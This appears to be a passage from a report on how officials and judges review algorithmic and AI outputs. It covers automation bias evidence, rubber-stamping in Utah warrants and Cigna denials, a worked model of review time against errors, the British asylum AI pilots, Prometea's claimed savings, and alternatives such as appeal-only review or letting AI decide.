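Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) tested for selective adherence, the bias discussed earlier in connection with judges. They ran three experiments in the Netherlands, comparing advice from an algorithm with the same advice from a human expert. Participants did not defer more to the algorithm than to the expert. The researchers found selective adherence in an experiment with members of the public, who were more likely to follow advice that matched a stereotype about a group, whether it came from the algorithm or the expert. They did not find it when they repeated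 the experiment with 1,345 civil servants. The repeat took place shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities had used a discriminatory algorithm, and the researchers suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to bias.

Results on automation bias also depend on who takes part. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. Five of the nine recruited people through an online work platform, where participants have reason to finish quickly, and gave them tasks in which they had no stake or expertise. Evidence of the bias was much weaker, or absent, when experts did their usual kind of work. This is encouraging for experienced officials, but a caseworker with 60 files to finish by evening may behave more like the hurried online workers.

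### What a high agreement rate can hide

As the discussion of the SCHUFA judgment showed, careful and careless officials can both agree with nearly every proposal. Counting disagreements doesn't tell them apart either. Suppose three officials each review the same 1,000 yes-or-no proposals, of which 50 are wrong.

| Official | Wrong proposals rejected | Correct proposals rejected | Agreement | Wrong final decisions |
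|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 40 | 10 | 95% | 20 |
| Erratic | 5 | 45 | 95% | 90 |
| Signs everything | 0 | 0 | 100% | 50 |

The careful and erratic officials have the same agreement rate, but the erratic one makes more than four times as many wrong decisions. Even signing everything unread would have been better than the erratic official's review. An agency could easily produce the erratic pattern by requiring staff to reject at least 5% of proposals to prove that they were thinking.

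Counting wrong and correct proposals separately reveals the difference. The careful official rejects 80% of the wrong proposals and about 1% of the correct ones, while the erratic official rejects 10% of the wrong ones and about 5% of the correct ones. To calculate these rates, evaluators must know which proposals were wrong. They can either have other people decide a random sample of cases again without seeing the output, or plant errors in a test.

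Without such a comparison, an agency can look for indirect signs that officials aren't checking. An official may approve a file in less time than it takes to read, never open the documents, or spend as long on two pages as on 20. Obvious mistakes in approved files are stronger evidence, because they show what the review missed. Large differences between officials with similar files suggest that they apply different standards, but don't show whose standard is right.

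### Three minutes for a search warrant

*Unwarranted Warrants* (de Figueiredo, Hashimoto and Thorley, 2025) analysed about 33,500 applications for search warrants that judges in Utah reviewed without AI from 2017 to 2020. A police officer fills in an electronic form and swears to the facts, and a judge decides whether there is probable cause, meaning sufficient grounds for the search. The system kept an unusually detailed record of these reviews, including when the judge opened each application and when the judge decided it.

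Judges approved 93% of applications on first submission and 98% eventually, excluding those that officers withdrew. The median review took three minutes and three seconds, and one in ten took a minute or less. The median denial took almost seven minutes. De Figueiredo and colleagues infer that judges expect to approve and finish quickly if everything looks normal.

Some of this speed has an innocent explanation. Police officers learn what judges require and may seldom submit a weak application. Applications for blood tests in drink-driving cases are often nearly identical, and judges took a median of just under two minutes to approve them. When these blood-test applications are excluded, the median is still only three minutes and 11 seconds.

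The time a judge took to approve an application had almost no correlation with its word count (0.069, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one). The result was about the same when the researchers counted only the words that described the facts, though length and approval time were related once they controlled for other factors. One judge took 46 seconds to approve a no-knock search at night on the basis of almost 2,700 words. Reading all of them in that time would have required a speed of about 3,500 words a minute, while an adult typically reads non-fiction at 238.

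The researchers also read 231 randomly chosen approvals, and another 40 of those that judges had granted within a minute. Most of the 231 seemed justified, but several had little support. In one, officers who had found a stolen gun under a car seat got permission to take DNA from two suspects without explaining what the DNA would help to prove.

One of the fastest approvals took 39 seconds. The warrant authorised the police to seize a rose gold iPhone with a clear case and a broken screen protector, but it named neither the owner nor a place, so read literally it covered anyone's phone of that description. The officer had apparently entered the phone in the field for the premises, and the judge seems to have let the software copy the form's contents into the warrant. The mistake was probably harmless, but it shows how a prefilled document can become a legal order without anyone reading the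 final text. A separate question about whose phone it was would have been harder to overlook.

At least some of the Utah judges reviewed the applications. Individual judges' approval rates ranged from nearly 100% to less than 80%, which would be hard to explain if nobody read them. Police officers told the researchers that they sometimes waited for a more favourable judge's shift. The study could not establish how many applications deserved approval, so the 98% approval rate may be too high or about right. The missed errors and impossible reading speeds are better evidence of poor review.

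The Utah judiciary disputes the study's findings and methods, and says it pointed out inaccurate data almost a year before publication, according to KSL NewsRadio's *Researchers question time spent approving search warrants. Utah Judiciary disagrees with conclusions* (2026). The judiciary's own data put the average review at about 12 minutes. That is partly compatible with the study's figure of three minutes, which is a median. If nine reviews take three minutes each and a tenth takes 93, the average is 12 minutes but the median is still three. The study's own average was about nine minutes after the researchers removed 17 extreme values. The study also counted time when a judge had opened an application and then done something else, so the recorded times probably overstate how long judges spent reading.

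### Signing in bulk

In the American foreclosure crisis that began in the late 2000s, mortgage company employees signed large numbers of court affidavits swearing that they personally knew the facts of each loan, although many had not read the files. This became known as robo-signing. Some of the most direct evidence came from the signers themselves, when homeowners' lawyers questioned them under oath. Since the 1941 *Morgan* decision, lawyers can seldom question judges or senior administrators that way, so evidence about how these officials review what they adopt has to come mostly from records.

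In 2023 ProPublica reported that, according to company records, doctors at the health insurer Cigna had spent an average of about a second on each of a large number of denied claims. Software had picked out the claims, and the doctors signed the denials in batches. Cigna disputed ProPublica's account. If the timing is right, the doctors could not have read the patients' files, even if the denials were correct under the insurance policy.

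In the Cigna case, the review time alone is strong evidence of rubber-stamping, because nobody can open and read a medical file in a second. Three minutes for a search warrant is ambiguous, since an experienced judge might need no longer for a short, familiar application. An agency that uses review times to detect rubber-stamping should therefore compare them with the length and difficulty of the files rather than apply one minimum to every case.

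### Do the proposed remedies work?

*Trusting the Tool* (2026), a paper about AI systems that rely too much on other software, summarises some experimental evidence that people are less likely to over-rely on a system if they decide before seeing its answer. This supports hiding the proposed classification of Berg's travel refunds until Keller has recorded his own. But relying less on a system does not necessarily improve decisions, because people who trust it less may also reject more of its correct advice.

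The order of work is also unlikely to prevent every kind of error. Researchers distinguish errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which they miss a problem the system did not flag. If the system proposes counting the refunds as income, an official who has already thought about the question may resist. But if the system fails to show the phone note, an official who relies on its display can decide first and still not learn of the call without looking in the file.

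*Trusting the Tool* reports that explanations can make over-reliance worse, perhaps because a fluent explanation is persuasive even when it is wrong. But explanations help when checking the output is easier than doing the task alone. The Los Angeles tool follows this principle by linking each recommendation to a passage in the file. Its good results are consistent with the principle but don't prove it, because the experiment compared the tool with no tool, not with the same recommendations without the links.

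The form of assistance matters too. Worledge and colleagues cite an experiment in which Nielsen and colleagues gave 206 law students AI help with legal complaints. Highlighting important passages cut the time they needed by 30% with no measured loss of quality. Summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality. Saving time is one of the main attractions of summaries, so this result is a reason to be cautious about giving officials a summary instead of a marked-up file.

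Training changed how judges in Pakistan used a chatbot. Those who took the JudgeGPT course used it more to improve and summarise text, and less for open-ended legal questions, where the instructors had warned them about invented answers. Judges who had the chatbot but took only the general course reported no significant increase in how often they used generative AI. Mehmood and colleagues therefore show that specific training can direct people towards safer tasks, but not that it helps judges notice a wrong answer.

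Information about a system's general accuracy may not be enough. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists accurate expectations of a system's performance as a possible remedy for automation bias. Sele and Chugunova told the students in their experiment that the estimates were wrong by 15 to 20 percentiles on average, but the students still left many of the largest errors uncorrected. Since every student received this information, the experiment can't show whether it helped a little. The result is consistent with the earlier argument that officials need to know which kinds of case a system gets wrong.

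Experience does not fully solve the problem either. In Utah, reviews were about 13 seconds shorter for each additional year a judge had served. Longer-serving judges may have become better at finding the important facts or more willing to approve without looking for them, and the time stamps don't show which.

None of these studies tested requiring officials to give reasons or planting errors for them to catch, so the case for both measures still rests mostly on argument. It is also unclear whether regular tests with planted errors make people more careful on ordinary days.

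An agency could test both remedies on simulated files. It could randomly assign caseworkers to review the same proposals with or without a duty to explain each judgment, and include some proposals with errors like the wrong classification of Berg's refunds. It should repeat the test some months later, since officials who write thoughtful reasons at first may later start pasting in stock ones.

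## How much time is saved if the review is real?

Real review can save time, but much less than the figures usually quoted for AI tools suggest. In the invented example below, a careful reviewer saves nearly half the time needed to decide a benefits case without help, while a hasty one saves almost nine-tenths but misses most of the system's errors. Published figures rarely allow this comparison because many measure how fast a system produces a document or how many days a case lasts, rather than the minutes an official spends on it.

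### A model of time and errors

Suppose Anna Berg's agency handles many overpayment cases like hers. Six symbols describe the work:

- *h* is the number of minutes an official needs to decide a case without the system.
- *r* is the number of minutes the official spends reviewing the system's output.
- *e* is the share of outputs that are wrong.
- *d* is the share of wrong outputs that the official catches.
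- *c* is the number of minutes it takes to correct an error once the official has caught it.
- *f* is the share of correct outputs that the official wrongly overturns.

Every case takes *r* minutes of review. In a share *e·d* of cases the official also finds an error and spends *c* minutes correcting it. Leaving aside the time spent on wrong overturns, the average time per case is therefore

*r* + *e·d·c*.

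The remaining errors are the ones the official misses, plus the ones the official creates by overturning correct outputs:

*e*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*)*f*.

The table uses invented numbers, with *h* = 60 minutes, *e* = 8% and *c* = 30 minutes. The careful review takes an average of 30 + 0.08 × 0.8 × 30 = 31.9 minutes.

| Review | *r* | *d* | Average time | Time saved | Errors left if *f* = 0 | Errors left if *f* = 2% |
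|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick | 6 min | 30% | 6.7 min | 89% | 5.6% | 7.4% |
| Careful | 30 min | 80% | 31.9 min | 47% | 1.6% | 3.4% |

Without any review, 8% of decisions would be wrong. If reviewers wrongly overturn 2% of correct outputs, the quick review barely improves on that.

With *f* = 0, the careful review takes about 25 minutes longer per case than the quick one and prevents four more errors in every 100 cases. Preventing each additional error therefore takes about 630 minutes, or ten and a half hours. An agency might decide that this is too much time to spend preventing a €20 mistake, but not one that leaves someone unable to pay the rent.

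Officials who work alone make mistakes too. If they got 5% of cases wrong, the quick review would be faster but slightly less accurate than working without the system, even with *f* = 0. The careful review would be both faster and more accurate.

Correcting errors takes up less than two of the 31.9 minutes. If a new version of the system halved its error rate to 4%, a careful review would be only about one minute shorter. A more accurate system therefore saves little time unless officials also review its output less thoroughly. An official who works through the whole case before looking at the output spends at least 60 minutes and saves no time.

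The value of *d* is the hardest to know. The law students in the Los Angeles experiment caught only half of one important kind of defect, and an agency can't assume that officials given 30 minutes will catch 80%.

### When review makes a good system worse

Review improves accuracy only if it leaves fewer errors than the system made:

*e*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*)*f* < *e*.

Subtracting *e*(1 − *d*) from both sides gives

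*e·d* > (1 − *e*)*f*.

Review reduces errors only if officials correct more wrong outputs than they spoil correct ones. If the system is wrong 8% of the time (*e*), and officials correct 80% of its errors (*d*) but spoil 2% of its correct outputs (*f*), they correct 6.4% of all outputs and spoil 1.8%, so review helps. If the system is wrong only 1% of the time, the same officials correct 0.8% of all outputs and spoil almost 2%. Review then raises the error rate from 1% to about 2.2% and takes half an hour per case.

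The break-even point is *e* = *f*/(*d* + *f*), which is about 2.4% for these officials. Below that error rate, their review does more harm than good if all errors count equally, but they may not. If missing a wrong demand for money is three times as bad as wrongly cancelling a correct one, and the officials' wrong overturns all favour the claimant, review is still worthwhile at *e* = 1%, because 3 × 0.8% is more than 2%.

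An agency could also have a second official confirm every overturn. If that reduced *f* to 0.5% without affecting *d*, the error rate would fall to about 0.7%, which is lower than the system's rate alone. Few cases would need the second official, so this would take little extra time. But it would make disagreeing with the system more work than agreeing, and officials might respond by letting more errors through.

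When officials adopt a system's outputs step by step, each decision is another opportunity to overturn a correct output. Suppose a case has three steps that require judgment, and the system gets each wrong 2.7% of the time, so about 8% of cases contain an error. If officials catch 80% of the errors at each step but also overturn 2% of the correct outputs, about 7.3% of cases still end with an error. Separate steps improve accuracy substantially only if they help officials notice errors without leading them to overturn more correct outputs.

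If a system becomes so accurate that review no longer reduces errors, the reason for having a human official has to be authority or answerability. An authorised signature takes seconds, but an official who must answer for the decision needs time to understand the case well enough to defend it, even if the output is correct. The agency would also have to keep checking that the system is that accurate, especially after a change in the law or the software.

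### Minutes saved in the British asylum pilots

The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, has run some of the few pilots that recorded how long officials worked and included a comparison group. Asylum decision-makers read interview transcripts that can run to 50 pages or more. According to its *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025), those who received an AI summary reviewed the transcript 23 minutes faster on average than colleagues without one, a saving of 32%. This implies that the review took about 72 minutes without the summary and 49 with it. A second tool, which finds and summarises policy information about asylum seekers' countries of origin, saved 37 minutes per case.

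Before decision-makers started, technical specialists reviewed every summary and removed the 9% that were inaccurate or incomplete. Officials handled those cases in the usual way. The 23-minute saving excludes the specialists' time. If nine cases in 100 save nothing, the average saving across all cases falls to about 21 minutes. If a specialist also needed, say, 15 minutes to compare each summary with its transcript, the department would save only about six minutes per case.

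Without the specialists, decision-makers would have had to find the faulty summaries themselves. That would have been slow, because the summaries did not show where in the transcript their information came from. Even after the specialists' check, 23% of users were not fully confident in the summaries.

The department also reviewed a sample of decisions and found similar quality in both groups. This is reassuring but not strong evidence, since participants recorded their own times and the pilots were small. The summary pilot covered 334 cases with the tool and 95 without. Interviewees felt the summaries had not influenced their decisions, though people may not notice such an influence. In *Asylum* (2026), a written answer to Parliament, the minister Norris explained that officials cannot use the summary tool to decide a claim. That rules out full automation but doesn't show how carefully officials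 read the transcript after seeing the summary.

The saving is also larger than earlier research suggests. In *Building a better lawyer* (2024), the experiment with 206 law students mentioned above, summaries alone saved no time. One possible explanation is that the asylum officials used the summaries partly to refresh their memory of a case, whereas the students were reading their cases for the first time.

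The Open Rights Group, which campaigns on digital rights, objects that checking AI output often adds to the workload and that saving time this way may reduce accuracy. Outsiders will find it hard to settle the matter because the department refused a request for information about the evaluation of the pilots. The ICO upheld the refusal in *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (2026), partly because the information concerned the formulation of government policy.

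### Better answers within the same time limit

*BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026) compared the quality of legal work with and without AI under the same time limit. Most of the 33 participants were law students, law graduates or legal trainees. They had up to two hours for each exam-style case in German law. They had to define the relevant legal terms and apply them to the facts, much as an official must do to classify Berg's travel refunds. Participants could use statutes, databases and the internet for every case, and were randomly allowed to use language models for some of them.

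On a 100-point scale, the 65 solutions written without AI averaged 50.0 and the 155 written with it averaged 65.7. The pass rate rose from 52% to 88%. A language model graded the solutions. Human reviewers who didn't know which solutions were written with AI found a similar difference of about 14 points in a sample of 30, but that sample was too small to rule out chance. Participants could skip cases, and the less experienced ones more often skipped cases they had to solve without AI, so the comparison may understate how much AI helped.

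The published results do not include the minutes participants used, so they provide no value for *h* or *r*. They do show that AI can be worth having even if it saves no time, because an agency could keep the full 60 minutes per case and get better decisions.

People working with AI scored about the same as the leading models working alone, which averaged 65.8. This result is less encouraging for human review, because it may mean that people did not correct many more errors than they introduced. But participants chose their own AI tools, and the researchers did not record which ones, so some participants may have greatly improved a weaker model's draft.

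Nagl and colleagues also describe a type of error that quick review is likely to miss. Open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained model for others to run, often wrote well-organised solutions based on the wrong legal provisions. A reviewer who checks only whether each step follows from the previous one will find nothing wrong, so the reviewer has to check the statute as well.

The study also shows a limit of the time and error model, which treats every output as either right or wrong. When three human reviewers graded the same solution, their highest and lowest scores differed by an average of 24 points. When experts disagree this much, the values of *e*, *d* and *f* depend partly on who decides which answer is correct.

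### What Prometea's figures measure

Some of the most impressive claims concern Prometea, a system that the public prosecutor's office of the city of Buenos Aires developed with a laboratory at the University of Buenos Aires. It compares a new case with earlier ones, proposes the solution used in similar cases and drafts the document. Many of the figures come from *PROMETEA* (2020) by Corvalán, who was both co-director of the laboratory and a deputy attorney general of the city. The Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *Argentina* and the Inter-American Development Bank's *PROMETEA* report others. The table also includes a separate system that courts in the province of Río Negro use for tax cases.

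| Task | Before | With the system | What the figure measures | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 opinions in housing cases | 174 days | 45 days | Speed of output | Corvalán |
| Tax rulings in a month | 255 | 1,440 | Volume of output | Corvalán |
| Cases processed in a month | 130 | 490 | Volume of output | Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice |
| Tender process | 90 minutes | 1 minute | Time to complete the process | Inter-American Development Bank |
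| Cases requiring trial | 167 days | 38 days | Elapsed time | Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice |
| Río Negro tax cases | 6.5 working days | 2.86 working days | Elapsed time | Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice |

None of these figures measures *r*. A case can wait five months for an hour's work, so a shorter queue greatly reduces the number of days a case takes without showing how carefully anyone read the file. Monthly output also depends on how many people do the work. Corvalán's account has no comparison group to separate the effect of the software from that of other changes in the office.

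Corvalán compares working time at Colombia's Constitutional Court, where Prometea could produce 14 documents in 16 minutes, a task that took a person two hours and 40 minutes. If those 16 minutes include human review, it must have been very short, since they allow just over a minute per document, and if they don't, the true saving is smaller. Corvalán also writes that the system cut the time for selecting urgent cases there from 96 days to two minutes. But Derechos Digitales' *AI and Inclusion* describes the project as a proof of concept, so the figure doesn't come from routine use.

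The evidence on accuracy is thin as well. Corvalán claims a 96% success rate and describes a test on 18 randomly chosen files from traffic accident cases, in which Prometea got 17 right in four minutes. Two of the 17 did not concern traffic accidents, and Prometea correctly referred them to a human. For the other 15, the correct answer was always that nothing had broken the causal link between the accident and the damage, so the test doesn't show that Prometea can recognise a case in which something did.

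The Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice adds that prosecutors must review Prometea's output, and that all 33 rulings it had suggested were approved. If 4% of its suggestions were wrong, a group of 33 would have about a one in four chance of containing no errors. The approvals are therefore compatible with both careful review and no review at all.

German courts use AI for more limited tasks. According to heise online's *Artificial intelligence in court*, Aleks (Lower Saxony and Bavaria) and Jano (Hesse and Baden-Württemberg) remove personal details from judgments before publication. Jano entered regular use in civil courts in December 2025. Another project in Lower Saxony, Maki, is meant to help with large groups of similar cases and support the legal analysis of files. The federal government reports that the algorithms have higher hit rates than manual work in routine tasks, but the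 article gives no timings. Finding names in a judgment is also much easier to check than a legal classification, so success at the first is weak evidence of success at the second.

### Where to spend the review time

An agency that can't spend 30 minutes on every case can focus its review on the cases or steps where errors are most likely or most harmful. Suppose 70% of its files are routine, with an error rate of 2%, and 30% are difficult, with an error rate of 22%. The overall error rate is still 8%. If routine files get the quick review and difficult ones the careful review, and *f* = 0, the average time is about 15 minutes, a saving of 75%, and 2.3% of decisions remain wrong.

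Sorting is the weak point. If a fifth of the difficult files are misclassified as routine, the error rate rises from 2.3% to about 3%. A program that considers only the monthly payment of €900 might classify Berg's file as routine.

*Key Considerations for the Use of Generative AI Tools in Legal Practice* (2025), from the AI Policy Consortium for Law & Courts, a group convened with the US National Center for State Courts, sorts tasks into four levels of risk. The guide is for courts and lawyers, so the last column of the table extends its categories to Berg's case.

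| Risk | Examples | Human involvement | Berg's case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Meeting summaries, routine dashboards | General supervision | Formatting the letter |
| Moderate | Legal research, transcription, routine filings | A person verifies the content | Extracting payroll records |
| High | Drafting opinions, predicting reoffending | A person reviews actively and decides | Classifying refunds, finding a breach |
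| Unacceptable | Automated decisions on incarceration, health or housing; assessing witnesses' credibility | AI should not decide, even with a human in the loop | Letting the system decide the waiver |

The risk levels help an agency decide where to start, but they don't specify how long a review should take or how many errors it should catch. Moderate and high risk both call for a "human-in-the-loop", so the difference between them depends on how thoroughly that person works. Sorting by task can also miss errors that begin in a less risky step. If the system loses the label "travel refund" while extracting the payroll records, even a careful official may classify the payment wrongly.

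Another approach is to review discretionary steps in full and the others more quickly. Berg's waiver would get the most attention, but the classification of her refunds, which involves no discretion under a rule like Germany's, would get little. An agency that saves time on every non-discretionary step will therefore miss some expensive mistakes. It would do better to review in full every step that requires judgment, whether or not it involves discretion, although this would save less time.

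Officials can approve arithmetic in groups once they have adopted the findings it depends on. If confirming one calculation takes a minute, confirming 1,000 takes almost 17 hours. If a named official instead spends five minutes checking the formula and a few examples for each batch of 50, the total falls to 100 minutes. However, the agency is more likely to miss an odd result in an individual case, and a faulty formula affects the whole batch. The agency also has to be sure that the calculation contains no hidden judgment. Australia's Robodebt scheme, for example, averaged people's annual income, which looks like arithmetic but assumes that they earned the same amount every fortnight.

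A caseload cap protects the time for review. The consortium's guide doesn't propose one, but an agency can estimate it from the model. In a working day of seven and a half hours, an official can complete seven or eight cases without the system, 14 with careful review, or about 67 with quick review. A cap of 14 would therefore nearly double output compared with working without the system. But if 200 cases arrived each day at an agency with ten officials, the backlog would grow by 60 a day, and some of the people waiting might urgently need a payment. Officials also might not use the extra time for review. Since files differ in length and difficulty, a limit based on expected review minutes would be fairer than a fixed number of cases.

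Audits can show whether the time spent on review is well spent. If a second official decides 5% of cases again without seeing the output, at 60 minutes each, the audit adds an average of three minutes per case. Out of 1,000 cases, 50 would be audited. If 1.6% of decisions are wrong, there is a 45% chance that those 50 contain no errors, so a clean audit is weak evidence of good review. A larger sample gives a better estimate but uses up more of the time saved.

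An audit also helps only the people whose files are in the sample. If the auditor finds that two of the 50 files misclassify a refund, probably around 38 of the other 950 do too, and the agency has to reopen the 950 to find them. Spot checks alone would not satisfy the draft British guidance either.

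## Would another division of work be better than adopting every step?

Stepwise adoption takes time and depends on officials noticing mistakes, which experiments suggest they often miss. Critics therefore propose other ways to divide the work. An agency could justify the whole system in public before using it, keep AI away from legal judgment, involve humans only on appeal, or let the AI decide. For some parts of Anna Berg's benefits case, one of these would probably work better than having Jonas Keller, the team leader, adopt each step.

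### Approving the system before anyone uses it

Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 policies that require or recommend human oversight. Twenty, all enacted or proposed laws, restrict decisions made solely by automated means, as Article 22 of the GDPR does. Some policies go further. In Canada, a human must make the final decision when a federal agency uses a high-risk system, and Washington State requires "meaningful human review" of high-impact decisions that involve facial recognition.

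Green finds two flaws in these policies. Most research suggests that people can't reliably do what the policies expect of them, and the promise of oversight makes a faulty system look safe enough to adopt. When the system fails, the agency and the vendor can blame the official who should have caught the error. This objection is especially strong against stepwise adoption. If Keller misses a wrong classification of Berg's travel refunds, the file contains his name and reasons, but not the name of whoever bought a system that counts every payment as income.

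Green would require the agency to pass two stages before using an algorithm. First, the agency would have to explain in writing why the algorithm suits the decision, with evidence that the algorithm improves human decisions and that the proposed oversight works. Second, it would have to publish this justification and get approval through a democratic review. An algorithm that violates fundamental rights or is untrustworthy would be rejected, no matter who oversees it.

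In the earlier model of review time, when reviewers wrongly overturned 2% of correct outputs, a 30-minute review left fewer errors than officials made alone, but a six-minute review left more. Evidence like this would justify using the system only with the 30-minute review. Any approval should therefore specify the review time, or the agency could win approval with 30-minute reviews and later cut them to six minutes.

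Defenders of stepwise adoption can accept almost all of this. A public hearing about the software can't determine whether Berg's phone call was a valid report, so someone still has to decide her case. Green wants to stop governments from relying on human oversight without evidence, but doesn't want to abolish it. In courts, Banks would likewise keep judges involved without leaving oversight to them alone.

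But stepwise adoption would also have to pass Green's test, and so far it has only partial support. Reviewers using the Los Angeles tool, which comes closest to stepwise adoption, were more accurate overall but still caught only half of the defects in the chain of title. An agency could cite that experiment to justify using AI to find facts in long files, though it would have much less evidence that officials catch errors in legal reasoning.

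Green's reading of the research now looks somewhat too pessimistic, since later trials and reviews found that judges often depart from risk scores and sometimes improve on them. Public approval can also become a formality, because few people will read a technical report on benefits software, and an agency that has already chosen a product can write the justification to fit it.

### Deciding what the human is for

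Crootof and colleagues describe a mistake they call the "MABA-MABA trap", after lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". A lawmaker makes this mistake by adding a person to supply the flexibility or compassion that an algorithm lacks, and assuming that the combination will have the strengths of each. The combination also has weaknesses of its own, because the person may stop paying attention or have too little time to be flexible or compassionate.

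The three authors disagree about how good algorithms and humans are at making decisions, and they take no side on which should decide. They want lawmakers to specify the human's role. Keller might be there to correct errors, give reasons, protect Berg's dignity, take responsibility, or slow the process down. In other systems, the human takes over in an emergency, helps people use the system, or is just a "warm body" kept on to preserve a job.

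These roles require different working conditions. Keller needs time and evidence to correct errors, legal power to take responsibility, and perhaps a conversation with Berg to treat her with dignity. A target of 60 files a day leaves him time to do little more than sign. Crootof and colleagues therefore recommend regulating the technology, the people and the organisation together, as regulators do with railways, nuclear reactors and medical devices.

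Stepwise adoption can meet much of this demand if the rules also cover what the screen displays, how many files each official gets and how managers treat disagreement. But it can also give a human a task that a machine does better, such as asking Keller to confirm a sum, mainly so that a human appears at every step. The argument therefore supports having fewer adoption points, placed where the official can contribute something.

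### Separating the AI's tasks from the official's

A more radical proposal is to stop mixing human and machine judgment, because AI assistance with a legal decision can be worse than openly letting the AI decide. People tend to assume that a system reasons as they do, so they look for human mistakes and overlook other kinds. They are worst at noticing errors in tasks they do badly themselves, which are often the tasks an agency most wants to give to AI. Their attention also fades over time, especially if they have other work to do while monitoring.

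The system may then effectively decide, even though everyone calls it an assistant. It may also have been tested less than a system openly authorized to decide, because people expect the human to catch its errors. Hidden delegation could therefore be more dangerous than open delegation. Keeping a human in the loop may be popular because it looks like a reasonable compromise between no AI and no human, just as shoppers often choose the middle of three products because it looks like a compromise.

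Under a strict separation, AI would do only bounded tasks that don't need a judge's expertise. It could sort files, remove names from published judgments, or transcribe a hearing, where the people present can correct the transcript at once. Summaries are more doubtful because the system selects what to leave out. When AI answers a question about the case or drafts the decision, nobody can cleanly separate its contribution from the judge's. Lawmakers would have to assign each such task either to a human or to AI, and they might bar AI from some tasks.

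In Berg's case, the system would fetch the payroll records, transcribe the call and calculate the debt from Keller's findings. Keller would classify the refunds, decide whether Berg breached her duty and consider the waiver without seeing any proposals from the AI. If fetching, arithmetic and formatting make up 20 of the 60 minutes he would need without the system, this division of work would cut his time to 40 minutes. Carefully reviewing the AI's proposals would take him about 32. The division would therefore take about eight minutes more per case than review, but the reasons would be clearly Keller's own, and he would keep practising the skills he needs.

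It might also lead to worse decisions. People did better legal work with AI in both the Los Angeles and the German experiments, which counts against the claim that mixing human and machine work generally combines the worst of each. But in the German experiment, people with AI did no better than the leading models alone.

The claim that open delegation attracts stricter safeguards is also doubtful. Michigan's unemployment system ran largely without officials and still produced false fraud accusations. The boundary between bounded tasks and legal judgment can be unclear too. If a search tool puts the phone note on the fifth page of results, Keller may miss it just as he would if a summary omitted it.

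Stepwise adoption can include the best part of this proposal if Keller records his own answer on the refunds before he sees the system's.

### Involving humans only on appeal

Some researchers have proposed replacing lower judges, such as county court judges in England, with software and keeping human judges in the higher courts to hear appeals. According to *The Ethics of Automating Legal Actors* (Valvoda, Thompson and colleagues, 2023), this is attractive because people would get quick decisions at first instance while experienced judges continued to develop precedent. In another version, an expert would check every decision before it took effect, which amounts to final sign-off.

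If humans review decisions only on appeal, the person who lost has to find the error and act in time. Suppose an agency sends 1,000 automated demands for repayment, 80 of them wrong, and human reviewers correct 90% of the wrong demands that people appeal. In the earlier model, careful review of every case left 16 errors if reviewers never overturned a correct output. For appeals to match that result, about 71 of the 80 people who received wrong demands, or 89%, would have to appeal.

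Far fewer people may appeal. Only 6% of defendants in the Los Angeles debt cases respond to the claim. If 6% of the people who received the 1,000 demands appealed, reviewers would correct about four of the 80 errors. At an hour per appeal, they would spend 60 hours, compared with about 530 to review every case carefully. Much of that time would be saved because people didn't object to debts they didn't owe.

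The kind of appeal matters too. Valvoda and colleagues note that an appeal court in a common law country typically reconsiders the legal arguments and accepts the facts found at first instance. If software found that Berg never reported her extra hours, and the appeal court accepted that finding, no human would ever consider the phone note, so she would need a full rehearing.

Valvoda and colleagues oppose automating judges in common law systems, partly because those judges make law as well as apply it. They argue that the models of 2023 couldn't read social situations at trial, settle the moral and political disagreements involved in developing the law, or justify decisions to the public. They also argue that even much better models could concentrate power, make the legal system more brittle and weaken policymakers' accountability. But they compare refusing the benefits of legal AI to withholding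 a new medical treatment, and think automating lawyers' work raises fewer problems.

Human judges who see only appeals would also develop the law from an unrepresentative set of cases. If people with small debts rarely appealed, a wrong reading of "income" could affect thousands of them before any judge saw it.

An agency could reduce the burden on claimants by suspending collection until they reply, or by sending every large demand to an official automatically. With such safeguards, review on appeal seems reasonable when the affected person can easily recognise the mistake. A debtor who receives an instalment plan in the English money claims service knows whether they can afford the payments. Berg is less likely to know that the law may treat a travel refund differently from wages, so an official should consider that question before she receives a demand.

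### Asking the parties to check first

The American Arbitration Association's AI Arbitrator combines several of these ideas. The parties check the system's summary of their claims before a human arbitrator reviews the draft award and gives it legal force.

One advantage of this over leaving people to appeal is that the parties can correct a misunderstanding before it affects the reasoning. It also uses knowledge the arbitrator lacks. But a correct summary doesn't guarantee a correct award, and the arbitrator still approves a finished draft instead of deciding each issue separately. Meliniotis's worry that a summary frames later reasoning also applies to a summary both parties have confirmed.

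Construction companies usually have lawyers and a strong financial reason to read the summary, while benefit claimants often lack both help and time. Berg's agency could still send her the payroll lines and the timeline of contacts before anyone classified anything, and ask what each payment was for. She could probably identify the travel refunds in a minute. The agency shouldn't treat silence as agreement, because few people respond to official letters about debts.

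### Letting the AI decide

The best argument for delegation is that a model may follow the law more reliably than a person. *Judge AI* tested this with an appeal that earlier researchers had given to 31 federal judges and 91 law students. The appeal came from the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. A senior officer had supported forces that committed atrocities, and the court had to decide whether he could be guilty of aiding and abetting if he had not specifically directed his support at the crimes.

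The researchers varied the defendant's attitude and the precedent. The defendant either regretted the violence and later worked for reconciliation, or showed no remorse and ridiculed the tribunal. The precedent supported either upholding the conviction or reversing it. The researchers considered only the precedent legally relevant. GPT-4o decided each of the four combinations 25 times.

The precedent significantly affected GPT-4o's decisions, but the defendant's character did not. The judges showed the opposite pattern. When the defendant was sympathetic and the precedent supported the conviction, GPT-4o upheld it every time, while only about 40% of the judges did. The students behaved more like GPT-4o than like the judges. Tests with many other models largely confirmed the result.

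GPT-4o did not always follow precedent. It upheld 98% of convictions when the precedent supported them, but the reported results imply that it still upheld about 76% when the precedent called for reversal. There were few judges, each had only an hour, and the precedent was only persuasive, so they were free to depart from it. GPT-4o also worked from its own summaries of the trial judgment and the precedent, because the full texts were too long for it. Newer models can read much longer files, so that limitation matters less now.

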